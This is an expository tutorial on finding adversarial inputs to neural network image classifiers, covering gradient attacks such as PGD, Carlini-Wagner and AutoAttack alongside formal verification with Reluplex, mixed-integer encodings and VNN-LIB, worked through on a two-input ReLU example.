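# Finding adversarial inputs to neural networks by formal search, and what it proves about robustness

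## Adversarial inputs and the question a formal search answers

An adversarial input is made by slightly altering an input that a neural network classifies correctly, so that the network gives the altered copy a different class. Formal search treats finding such inputs as a mathematical problem. It starts from a trained network, one input and a limit on how far that input may change. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial input within the limit or proves that none exists. Ordinary testing cannot provide this proof, because even someone who tries a million altered images and finds no mistake has left other images within the limit unchecked.

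A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Write s(x, c) for the score of class c at input x, and y for the true class. The margin at x is

m(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, c), where the maximum runs over every class c other than y.

The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. The network classifies x correctly when the margin is positive and misclassifies x when it is negative.

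Test accuracy is the share of a held-out set of inputs that the classifier gets right, so it describes the classifier's behavior only on those inputs. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels and a test set of 10,000 images. Changing each of the 784 pixels in one image by at most one brightness level out of 256 can produce roughly 10^374 different images. A network could misclassify many of these and still score 99% on the test set.

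In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that tiny changes to an image, of a size that normally leaves its class alone, can routinely be found that make a network misclassify it. They took an image and a wrong class, and looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that made the network answer with that class while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they used an approximate optimiser. Two small MNIST networks, with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%, dropped to 0% accuracy on their training images after average changes of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel (root mean square). Larger random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same two networks, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of about 5%.

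The comparison with noise matters more than the headline figure because it shows that adversarial inputs can lie very close to an image and still be so rare around it that random sampling misses them. Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of the altered images fooled networks with other architectures or other training data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Their optimiser could not prove that the adversarial input it found was the nearest one or, when it found none, that none existed. Later gradient-based attacks, such as PGD (projected gradient descent), have the same limitation.

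### Perturbation balls and the robustness query

Proving that no adversarial input exists nearby requires a definition of "nearby". The usual definition is a perturbation ball, which contains all inputs x′ within distance ε of the original x under a chosen norm. Three norms are common.

- Under ℓ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single coordinate.
- Under ℓ2, it is the ordinary Euclidean distance.
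- Under ℓ1, it is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

With two inputs, the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls are a square, a disc and a diamond. They differ far more when there are many inputs. Raising all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1, whereas turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in all three. At equal radius the ℓ∞ ball contains the other two, so a proof for it also covers them, but a proof for either of them does not cover the whole ℓ∞ ball. Because "robust at 0.1" has no definite meaning without the norm, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts both the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification.

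Formal search mostly uses ℓ∞, partly for convenience. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that the ℓ∞ ball is a set of linear constraints keeping each coordinate of x′ within ε of its original value. For images, additional constraints keep pixels in their valid range.

The robustness query for x and ε is then:

Is there an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and m(x′) < 0?

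Equivalently, we can ask whether the minimum of m over the ball is negative. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) use this form in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* and note that the search need not find the exact minimum. It can stop once it finds a point with a negative margin or proves that the margin is above zero everywhere in the ball.

Programs that answer such queries are called verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification describes a counterexample, which for robustness is an input in the ball that the network assigns to a different class. The terms can be confusing at first because "satisfiable" is the bad outcome, meaning that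 an adversarial input exists, while "unsatisfiable" means that the verifier has proved the network robust within the ball.

### ReLU networks and a two-input example

Unlike everything so far, the search depends on what is inside the network. Much of the work concerns networks built from ReLUs. Each ReLU takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get z, and outputs max(0, z). When z is positive, the ReLU is on and passes z through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so the only nonlinearity is the switch between them.

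The activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, the whole network is a single linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern fill a region with flat sides, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear. Finding the lowest margin within one region is easy, but n ReLUs allow up to 2^n patterns, each with its own region to search. Many ReLUs never switch within a small ball, so the search needs to consider only one case for each of them. A ReLU is unstable if its z can be positive or negative within the ball, in which case the search may have to try both.

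A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and the original input is (0, 0). Its two ReLUs receive

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2.

There are two classes. The true class always scores 1, and the other class scores ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The margin is therefore

m = 1 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).

| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | ReLU(z1) | ReLU(z2) | Margin m |
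|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The network classifies the first two points correctly and gets the third wrong. At (0.1, 0.3) the first ReLU is on and the second is off, and the margin is 1 − x1 − x2 wherever that pattern holds. The point (0.6, 0.2) is an adversarial input for any ℓ∞ ball around (0, 0) with radius ε ≥ 0.6.

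### The first formal searches

Attempts to prove properties of neural networks are older than the discovery of adversarial inputs. Bunel and colleagues credit Zakrzewski with the first method, which was for networks with one hidden layer. Pulina and Tacchella followed in 2010 with a tool that replaced smooth activation functions with piecewise linear approximations, but it could handle at most 20 hidden units.

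In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers. Their tool replaces the continuous region around an image with a finite set of small steps and checks them exhaustively. It then repeats the check in the next layer of the network with refined steps. The tool uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. The argument for using steps is that digital images are already discrete.

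A demonstration by Huang and colleagues shows how checking a grid of points can miss a change of class. They trained a ReLU network with two inputs to tell points above a curve from points below it, and it reached more than 99% accuracy. They then checked nine grid points in a square extending 1.0 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). All nine had the same class, although the class changed elsewhere in the square. The guarantee holds only if the steps are so fine that the class cannot change undetected within one, and they concede that computing such steps is not practical. For images they instead refine the steps, in the worst case down to single units.

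In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made this objection and removed the grid. Their solver treats the ball as a continuous set and handles the ReLUs exactly. They ran it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs, five possible advisories and 300 ReLUs. (These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, which flips the signs but changes nothing else.) For one network, they tested robustness around five arbitrary points at five radii. Around the first point, the solver found adversarial inputs at radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, taking 24 to 239 seconds each, and proved there were none at 0.025 and 0.01. Around the fifth point, it proved robustness at all five radii, but the proof at 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours.

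That is slow for a network with 300 ReLUs, partly because the problem is hard in general. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can check a proposed adversarial input quickly by running the network on it, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case.

### Soundness, completeness and the order of three distances

A verifier is sound if it never labels a ball safe when the ball contains an adversarial input. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown".

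A complete verifier, as Tjeng and colleagues describe it, works with the exact set of outputs that the network can produce from inputs in the ball. An incomplete verifier works with a relaxation, a simpler and larger set that contains all of those outputs. If the margin is positive throughout the larger set, it is also positive throughout the exact set, so the proof is valid. If the larger set includes a negative margin, the verifier may only have found a spurious counterexample, a point that looks adversarial under the relaxation but that the real network classifies correctly. The relaxation takes much less computation. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that many later tools give up completeness to keep soundness and handle larger networks. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a complete verifier that runs out of time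 also returns no answer.

So far the radius has been given in advance. One can also ask how far away the nearest adversarial input is. This is the minimum adversarial distance:

r* = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : m(x′) < 0 }.

r* is defined as an infimum because the margin may be zero at distance r* and turn negative only just beyond it. It is also called the "minimum adversarial distortion" or "robust radius". For a two-class linear classifier with weights w and constant b, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the Euclidean r* as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from x to the decision boundary. A deep ReLU network has no such formula, so one bounds r* from above and below.

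A certified radius is a distance within which some method has proved that no adversarial input exists. If the method is sound, the certified radius cannot exceed r*. Any adversarial input that anyone finds, by whatever means, lies at least r* away, since r* is the distance to the nearest. Hence

certified radius ≤ r* ≤ distance of any adversarial input found.

This ordering places r* between 0.025 and 0.05 for the first ACAS Xu point. In the two-input example, the point (0.6, 0.2) shows that r* is at most 0.6 in ℓ∞. If a certified radius is larger than the distance to a genuine adversarial input, it violates the ordering, so the proof is wrong.

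The upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial input can be far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares them on ten MNIST images, using PGD for the upper bound and relaxations for the lower bound, or certified radius. For networks trained normally or on adversarial inputs, the PGD bound was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. One can't tell from these two numbers alone whether PGD missed closer adversarial inputs or the relaxation gave too low a bound, so a small certified radius is weak evidence that a network is fragile.

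All of this assumes that the network classifies the original input correctly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate alone bounds only the distance to the nearest change of class. A verifier run around a misclassified image, or around one that an attacker has already altered, can produce a valid proof that the wrong answer is stable. In their extreme case, a classifier gives every input the same class, so every point gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. Certifying wrong answers is easy to guard against on a labelled test set, but not in deployment, where nobody knows the true class.

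### What the ball leaves out

The ball is only a proxy for the changes that should not matter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that image classification has no formal specification beyond matching human judgement, so the user has to supply a region in which every point should have the same class.

A change to an image can be small in norm but obvious to people, or large in norm but hard to see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible to people but moves the image a long way in any of the three norms. A proof for a small ball around the image does not cover such changes.

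In the opposite failure, the proof is correct but the model's answer is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 in ℓ∞. This means that for 87% of test images, the model was right and provably gave the same answer for every input within that distance. They then altered digits by hand, within the same distance, until they looked like other digits. People gave 88% of the altered images a new label, and the model's class matched the human label for only 12% of them.

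An ε of 0.4 is large. At 0.5 the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so no classifier could be robust around two digits of different classes. A smaller ε helps here, but no fixed distance matches human labels in general. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

Researchers still use these balls. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the practice, arguing that small balls approximate perceptual similarity and that methods developed for them carry over to other sets of changes. The first argument depends on the choice of ε. The second seems stronger, because a verifier needs a precisely described set but works the same way whether or not that set was well chosen.

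## Running gradient-based attacks first

A single adversarial input settles a robustness query, however it was found. Practical procedures therefore try a gradient-based attack before any formal search. An attack of 100 steps takes roughly 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the network, which usually finish in seconds, whereas a formal search can take hours. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the usual verification loop, which searches for a counterexample before computing the first bound.

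An attack also helps when the goal is to find the minimum adversarial distance r*. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex to narrow down r* for small MNIST networks, starting each search from an adversarial input that an attack had found. The closer that input was to the original, the fewer slow verifier calls the search needed.

### From one step to projected gradient descent

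The gradient of the margin, ∇m(x), lists how fast the margin changes as each coordinate of the input increases. One backward pass computes it. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ.

If each coordinate may change by at most ε, the right-hand side is lowest when every coordinate moves the full ε against the sign of its own derivative:

x′ = x − ε sgn(∇m(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The predicted drop in the margin is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so small derivatives at hundreds of pixels can add up to a change of class. The prediction is exact only if the network is linear between x and x′. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that FGSM was designed to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks and was never intended as a strong test of robustness.

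Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size α in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Project the result back into the ball. Under ℓ∞ this just means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value, and for images also to the valid pixel range.
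5. Stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise go back to step 2 until the steps run out.

With Π for the projection, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ − α sgn(∇m(xᵗ))).

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes the update with a plus sign because it increases the cross-entropy loss instead of decreasing the margin. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. With two classes it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin. With more classes, the two updates can point in different directions.

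### The attack on the two-input network

The example network has margin m = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose PGD searches the square around (0, 0) in which each coordinate runs from −0.6 to 0.6, starting at (−0.3, 0.5) with α = 0.1. Only the first ReLU is active at this point, so the gradient of the margin is (−1, −1) and both coordinates rise until x2 reaches the edge of the square.

| Step | Point (x1, x2) | Margin |
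|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.3, 0.5) | 0.8 |
| 1 | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−0.1, 0.6) | 0.5 |
| 7 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0 |
| 8 | (0.5, 0.6) | −0.1 |
| 9 | (0.6, 0.6) | −0.2 |

The eighth step produces an adversarial input. An attack limited to five steps would have stopped at (0.2, 0.6) with a margin of 0.2 and reported failure.

If PGD instead starts at (−0.4, 0.1), both ReLUs are off and the margin stays at 1 under any small change, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. The same happens wherever x1 ≤ −|x2|, a triangle that covers a quarter of the square. A new random start can help, but extra steps or another loss can't, because both class scores are constant in the triangle. One start fails with probability 1/4, so five independent starts all fail with probability (1/4)⁵ = 1/1024. Every start outside the triangle reaches a margin of −0.2 within twelve steps of size 0.1.

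At the exact center, both ReLUs receive 0, where the ReLU function has a corner and no unique slope. Software usually takes the slope to be 0, which makes the gradient zero, so FGSM returns the original input unchanged and PGD started from the center also fails. If the convention were a slope of 1, a single FGSM step would land on (0.6, 0), with margin −0.2.

### The loss, and the Carlini-Wagner objective

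On larger networks cross-entropy can create flat regions of its own. Write s_c for the score of class c and p_c for its probability. The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇s_y + Σ p_c ∇s_c, summed over the classes c other than y.

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_c is close to 0, so all the terms shrink. A method that uses only signs can still work with tiny values, but not once computer arithmetic rounds them to exactly zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates this on a defended network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD achieved little. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no classification, made PGD work much better.

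The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoids the problem by working on the scores directly. It also asks for a nearby adversarial input instead of fixing the radius in advance. The attacker chooses a wrong class t as the target and minimizes

A targeted gradient-based attack can search for an adversarial input x′ close to the original input x by minimizing ‖x′ − x‖ + λ·g(x′), where g(x′) = max(max s(x′, i) − s(x′, t), 0) and the inner maximum runs over all classes i other than the target class t. Here s(x′, i) is the network's score for class i, and λ sets the weight of g relative to the distance.

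The second term is positive until class t's score reaches the highest other score, and zero from then on. For an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, one can replace g with max(m(x′), 0). In Carlini and Wagner's tests under ℓ2, the attack rarely succeeded when the weight λ was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with less effective results. Implementations therefore typically repeat the run to find a good value of λ.

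*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) shows how much the scores matter. On two small CIFAR-10 networks, this attack succeeded every time with the score-based objective. With an objective based on probabilities or cross-entropy, its success rate fell to 88.62% and 93.41%.

### AutoAttack and current practice

Each attack misses some adversarial inputs, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack. It runs them with fixed settings and counts the network as not robust at an input if any of the four succeeds.

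- **APGD on cross-entropy.** APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD on the DLR loss.** DLR (difference of logits ratio) is, in its untargeted form, the negative margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves it unchanged, so overconfidence cannot flatten it in the same way. The targeted form has a slightly different denominator, and AutoAttack runs it against nine wrong classes.
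- **Targeted FAB.** The fast adaptive boundary attack looks for the nearest adversarial input by repeatedly treating the decision boundary as flat. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).
- **Square Attack.** This is a random search with 5,000 queries to the network, and it uses no gradients at all.

The three gradient-based attacks take 100 iterations per run. On 49 defended networks without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13. (Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial input.)

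AutoAttack is still the usual benchmark. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it the de facto standard, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness on 1,024 images per network. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) lists two older attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, among the widely used methods.

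The broadest comparison supports the choice of APGD. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 implementations within a fixed budget of passes through the network. It scored each by how close it came to the smallest change that any attack found for each input. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, targeted and untargeted APGD scored 97.6% and 97.5%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to run more than one.

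### Steps, restarts and targets

The number of steps an attack needs depends on the step size. In the two-input square, an attack may have to travel nearly the full width of 1.2, which takes up to twelve steps of 0.1. For CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues expect attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one brightness level each. Their test for convergence is to double the number of steps and check that the success rate doesn't rise. AutoAttack's default limit may be too low by this standard. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) let APGD and FAB run past the default limit. The attacks often found their best points only after that limit, and the number of steps they needed varied from image to image.

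A fixed step size is rarely the best choice. None of the top-ranked attacks in AttackBench uses one.

The evidence on restarts is more mixed. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, far apart but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, so a few starts seemed about as good as many. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts barely lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy, from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, which may explain part of the drop but probably not all of it. Both findings can be true, because a small difference in loss can change the class when the margin is near zero. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues report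 that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier studies.

Restarts also use up the budget of permitted passes. In AttackBench, APGD scored 97.5% in its original code and 77.5% in ART, a popular library. The paper traces such gaps to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the budget before the attack could try smaller radii.

Targeting each wrong class in turn often works better than an untargeted attack because it searches in several directions, even though the untargeted attack's goal is easier in principle, since any wrong class counts. Croce and Hein's targeted version of APGD outperformed the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and two other photograph collections, though the untargeted version usually did better on MNIST.

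### How attacks fail, and how to notice

Some of PGD's failures come from the shape of the margin. PGD goes downhill, so it can settle in a local minimum, where the margin is still positive but every small step raises it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues could examine such cases because Reluplex had found the nearest adversarial inputs. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial input and towards a poorer local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent helped little. A small step towards that input was enough, but an attacker wouldn't know where it is. Flat regions, like the triangle in the two-input example, stop the descent altogether.

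Other failures come from masked gradients, where the gradient gives the attack no useful information although adversarial inputs exist. A defense can cause this by adding randomness or a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, and very confident outputs can cause it too. For one defended CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, APGD on cross-entropy left an accuracy of 89.48%, which alone would suggest a highly robust network, but APGD on the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 0%. An attacker can get around a rounding step by keeping it in the forward pass and treating it as the identity in the backward pass, and can handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws.

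An attack can also fail because it targets the wrong output. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defense that gives each real class a "dummy" partner and maps any dummy answer back to its real class. AutoAttack pushes inputs into the dummy class, which leaves the final answer correct. An attack that pushed inputs away from both classes cut the measured robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 58.61% to 29.52%. The margin has to be based on the system's final answer, including any processing after the network.

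Some attacks also fail because of bugs in their code. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of a run even when only an earlier point was adversarial.

Several signs give a failing attack away:

- **Success keeps rising with more steps or restarts.** The search has not converged. In the two-input example the chance of success goes from 75% with one start to 94% with two and 99.9% with five.
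- **The loss is still improving at the end of a run.** Pintor and colleagues flag an attack if the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement.
- **A method without gradients does better.** On one defended network that Croce and Hein tested, FAB found nothing and the better APGD variant left an accuracy of 32.34%, while Square Attack brought it down to 20.44%.
- **The attack fails even with no limit on ε.** Adversarial inputs certainly exist at some distance, so the attack must be at fault. The two-input network would raise this alarm, since its flat region extends to the left without end and a start inside it never escapes.

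Pintor and colleagues caution that a clean result on all their indicators still doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

### What a failed attack permits one to say

A failed attack shows only that this attack, with its loss, step size, number of steps and starting points, found no adversarial input in this ball. The lowest margin it reached is an upper bound on the true minimum, but the bound can be loose. For example, PGD started from (−0.4, 0.1) reaches a lowest margin of 1 in a square where the margin goes down to −0.2.

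On a test set, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. The two bounds are occasionally close. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the proved lower bound was 93.32%.

Even many failed restarts don't give a probability that the ball is safe. Calculating the figure of 1/1024 in the two-input example required knowing that three quarters of all starts succeed, and nobody knows that share for a real network. If one start in a million led to an adversarial input, 1,000 random restarts would all miss it 99.9% of the time.

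## Encoding the network exactly for a solver

When attacks find no adversarial input, the robustness query is still unanswered, and answering it requires a solver that can reason about every input in the ball at once. The solver needs the network and a description of the input to search for, usually as two separate files.

### The query as a file

The network file is in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a trained model as a graph of operations with their weights. The same file can run in deployment, so the verifier works on the model that people will actually use. The other file is in VNN-LIB, a language for stating constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. After a line with the version number, a VNN-LIB 2.0 query for the two-input example at ε = 0.6 looks like this:

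```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] -0.6))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -0.6))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.6))
(assert (> Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
```

Here X[0,0] and X[0,1] stand for x1 and x2, Y[0,0] for the true class's score, and Y[0,1] for the other score. The first four assertions confine the input to the square, and the last requires the wrong class to win. The file describes a counterexample, so "satisfiable" means that an adversarial input exists. With ten classes, the last line would join nine comparisons with "or", because a win by any wrong class is a counterexample.

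Version 1.0 of the language was little more than a list of such assertions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with this version. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. Anyone who wanted to compare two networks had to merge their ONNX files first, so the verified file was no longer the deployed one.

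Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a precise definition of what each query means. A query can now cover several networks, networks with several inputs and outputs, and values in the hidden layers. It can also declare two copies of the same network to express properties that compare two inputs, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output". The solver can then reuse bounds from one copy in the other.

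The query above also introduces a type, "real", which lets the solver treat the network as an exact function on the real numbers, although a computer will run it with rounding. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a proof about this exact function may not hold for the program that actually runs.

ONNX still has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what any model format must supply and defining VNN-LIB relative to that list. Uptake of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a 2.0 version, though tools fell back on 1.0 for constructs they did not support.

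### Reluplex: repairing ReLUs before splitting on them

Most of the query is linear. The square is a set of linear inequalities, and each z is a weighted sum of earlier values. Only the ReLUs, y = max(0, z), are not linear. One exact encoding of a ReLU requires either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. A general SMT solver can handle these either-or constraints, but it may try every combination, which for n ReLUs means up to 2^n linear problems. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives this as one reason the direct approach does not scale.

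Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to put off these choices. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a value, and these values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside the variables' bounds. It repeatedly picks a variable outside its bounds and moves it back, adjusting other variables so that the equations still hold. If no other variable has room to move, the system has no solution.

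Reluplex stores each ReLU as a pair of variables, z and y, and lets them temporarily violate y = max(0, z). It first brings variables back within their bounds, then repairs broken pairs by changing z or y. In the two-input example, suppose we ask for a margin of −0.2 or lower, which means y1 + y2 ≥ 1.2. One possible run is:

| Action | x1 | x2 | z1 | y1 | z2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
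| Raise y1 so that y1 + y2 = 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the first ReLU by raising z1, which raises x1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Bring x1 back to 0.6, which raises x2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Every constraint now holds, so (0.6, 0.6) is an adversarial input, and Reluplex never had to decide whether a ReLU was on or off.

Repairs do not always converge. If we require y1 + y2 ≥ 1.1 instead, the same steps lead to (0.6, 0.5), where z2 is 0.1 but y2 is still 0. Raising y2 to 0.1 lowers y1 to 1.0, because the solver is holding the sum at 1.1, and this breaks the first ReLU. Lowering z1 to match moves x2 to 0.4 and breaks the second ReLU again. Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits on a ReLU once the count reaches five, handling the on and off cases separately. With both ReLUs on, the requirement becomes 2·x1 ≥ 1.1, which simplex solves immediately.

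A split also narrows the bounds on other variables, which may show that more ReLUs must be on or must be off in that branch. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. For one safety property, Reluplex finished its proofs on 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits, or roughly 37,000 per network, while each network has up to 2^300 activation patterns.

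Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries, all satisfiable, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds each. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three in a second each and timed out on the other five. Judging by its logs, those five were the queries where it couldn't avoid splitting into cases.

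### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose we know that a ReLU's input z always lies between l and u within the ball, with l < 0 < u, so that the ReLU is unstable. Tjeng and colleagues encode it with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≥ 0

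If a = 0, the last two inequalities force y = 0 and the second then requires z ≤ 0, which is the ReLU when it is off. The first reduces to z ≥ l, which we already know. If a = 1, the first two force y = z and the last then requires z ≥ 0, which is the ReLU when it is on. The third reduces to z ≤ u, which we also know. The encoding is therefore exact. A stable ReLU needs no extra variable, because either y = z or y = 0 holds throughout the ball.

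At ε = 0.6, both z1 and z2 in the two-input example range from −1.2 to 1.2, so both ReLUs are unstable. The whole query becomes:

minimize 1 − y1 − y2

subject to −0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and −0.6 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6,

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

and, for i = 1 and 2, yi ≤ zi + 1.2(1 − ai), yi ≥ zi, yi ≤ 1.2·ai, yi ≥ 0 and ai ∈ {0, 1}.

Each choice of a1 and a2 is one activation pattern and leaves an ordinary linear program.

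| a1, a2 | Region of the square | Margin there | Minimum margin | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | x1 ≤ −\|x2\| | 1 | 1 | everywhere in the region |
| 1, 0 | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | 1 − x1 − x2 | −0.2 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 0, 1 | x2 ≤ −\|x1\| | 1 − x1 + x2 | −0.2 | (0.6, −0.6) |
| 1, 1 | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 1 − 2·x1 | −0.2 | every point with x1 = 0.6 |

The minimum over the square is −0.2, so the query is satisfiable. PGD had already reached −0.2, but only the four linear programs prove that no input in the square gives a lower value.

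With hundreds of unstable ReLUs, there are too many patterns to solve each one separately. A mixed-integer solver starts by letting each binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1, which relaxes the query to a single linear program. If the minimum of this program is positive, the ball is safe. Otherwise the solver fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1 and solves again. Specialized branch-and-bound methods adapt this general strategy to neural networks.

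### Why the bounds matter so much

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but that first linear program, in which a may be fractional, depends heavily on them. Its four inequalities allow y to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), a straight line above the ReLU that rises as the bounds widen.

In the example at ε = 0.3, the true minimum margin is 0.4. With the tight bounds of −0.6 and 0.6, the linear program gives a minimum of 0.1, which proves the ball safe without fixing any pattern. With the old bounds of −1.2 and 1.2, which are still valid, the linear program gives −0.5 and the solver has to split. Each loose bound also loosens the bounds in the next layer, and stable ReLUs begin to look unstable.

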